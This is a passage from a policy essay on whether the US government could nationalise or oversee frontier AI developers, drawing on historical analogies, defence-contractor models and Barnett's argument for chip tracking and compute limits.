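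| War | Military use, but no general mobilisation | A world war had just ended | Peace | Orders continue in peacetime |

AI's closest similarity to atomic energy is its physical bottleneck, since a government can restrict chips much as it restricted uranium. Leading AI developers are also easier to supervise because there are few of them. But a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so controlling chips would do much less to stop someone from using a stolen model than from training a new one.

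Foreign competition is usually an argument for a government project, but it can also lead a government to leave companies alone. It helped open nuclear power to private firms in 1954, and it was one of Trump's reasons for delaying the order on AI testing in May 2026.

Civilian demand and private finance make AI more like the internet and are probably the biggest obstacles to nationalisation. Taking over an AI developer would disrupt a product that millions of people use and replace investors who are still willing to fund development.

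Seizing an AI company is also less attractive because the company depends on its staff. Grogan argues that many AI researchers come from abroad or have worked in several countries, and would not meet the personnel rules for classified work. A secret government laboratory might therefore have to start without some of the people it most needed.

The clearest difference from the 1940s is that there is no world war. A large war could make civilian demand matter much less, as it did for the railways, and give the government stronger legal powers. It would probably make temporary control more likely than permanent ownership, as in the First World War.

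### AI developers as defence contractors

An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that the leading American developers will become more like defence contractors. They would stay privately owned but work on classified projects, employ people with security clearance, report to the government and serve it first in a crisis. The essay argues that this suits the American system better than government ownership, which would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and constitutional rights.

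One developer has already moved towards the public sector. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models. Grogan points out that this put a frontier developer inside a company that already had military contracts, staff with security clearance and a satellite network that the armed forces use. This happened without a government agency buying anything or forcing anyone to sell.

The comparison is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Lockheed Martin gets most of its revenue from the US government, so it can hardly refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic's disputed Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, and would matter little to a company of that size. In this respect AI developers look more like the chipmakers of the 1970s, many of which lost interest in military work as their civilian markets grew.

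The government can influence frontier AI developers without being their main customer. They want its help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, and an order restricting exports can cost them far more revenue than a cancelled government contract. The government could therefore treat them much like defence contractors.

Other companies may also share this control. A warning from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, led to the June directive, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become unofficial regulators. Release decisions would then involve the developer, its cloud provider and the government.

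### Is authority over military uses enough?

Grogan's claim that every major dual-use technology comes under government authority is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. In the main text, Grogan limits the claim to "national security applications" and explains that authority does not mean "ownership of the underlying physics or mathematics". Grogan also concedes that the US government lost its fight to control encryption, but still counts encryption as support for the claim, on the grounds that the government had established the principle that it must have access. That is a very generous reading, since the policy failed.

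Even the government's authority over military uses of AI was incomplete in 2026. The day after it rejected Anthropic's two restrictions, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that included very similar ones, which ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. Grogan thinks the government objected to a supplier being free to change its terms or withdraw its service, not to the restrictions themselves. Even if that is true, OpenAI kept some influence over how the armed forces could use its models.

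Authority over military uses is therefore not enough to count as public-sector development. The Pentagon also decides how soldiers use commercial lorries, but the lorry industry remains private. The two conditions from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop are a better test because they cover whether the government decides when development starts and stops, and whether it gets the finished model. As far as the public record shows, the US government met neither condition for the leading companies' best models in December 2026.

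Grogan also predicts that government agencies will take open-weight models, train them further on classified data and eventually develop systems more capable than commercial ones. This would meet a stricter test because the agencies would be doing development themselves, although they would still depend on a company having built the original model. OpenAI made the first step easier in August 2025 when it released two models that anyone can download and adapt. Grogan gives no direct evidence that classified systems are overtaking commercial ones, and outsiders might not find out if they were.

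### Could governments lose the ability to intervene?

Predictions of a government takeover usually assume that governments will still be able to control AI when they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries that they may wait too long. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. The paper describes fifteen developments that could make restraint harder. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the public release of a very dangerous model.

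Barnett wants to preserve the option of an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing. Governments would move most AI chips into monitored data centres and let other countries check for violations. This may be feasible while a frontier model needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, because data centres of that size are hard to hide.

Better training methods will make it harder for inspectors to detect the training of a dangerous model, by reducing the number of chips needed. Estimates of how much these methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today. With the same chips and training time, it would need about 410 after five years at the slower rate (100,000 ÷ 3⁵), or about 28 after two years at the faster one (100,000 ÷ 60²).

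Finished models are even harder to contain. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a foreign government that no copies were left.

Governments might still control the most capable models, since these would probably continue to need the largest data centres. But they would lose control of older capabilities as these became cheap to reproduce. A government could accept that loss if it only wanted the best models for its armed forces, but not if it wanted to stop anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous model.

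Nationalisation would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A government that owned every American developer would still have to deal with Chinese developers and with models already downloaded. Other countries would also need to check what its laboratories were doing, and Barnett warns that states may refuse inspections of military data centres and classified research.

Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report on their models' abilities and their stocks of hardware, none of which requires public ownership. The United States had a reporting requirement until Trump repealed it.
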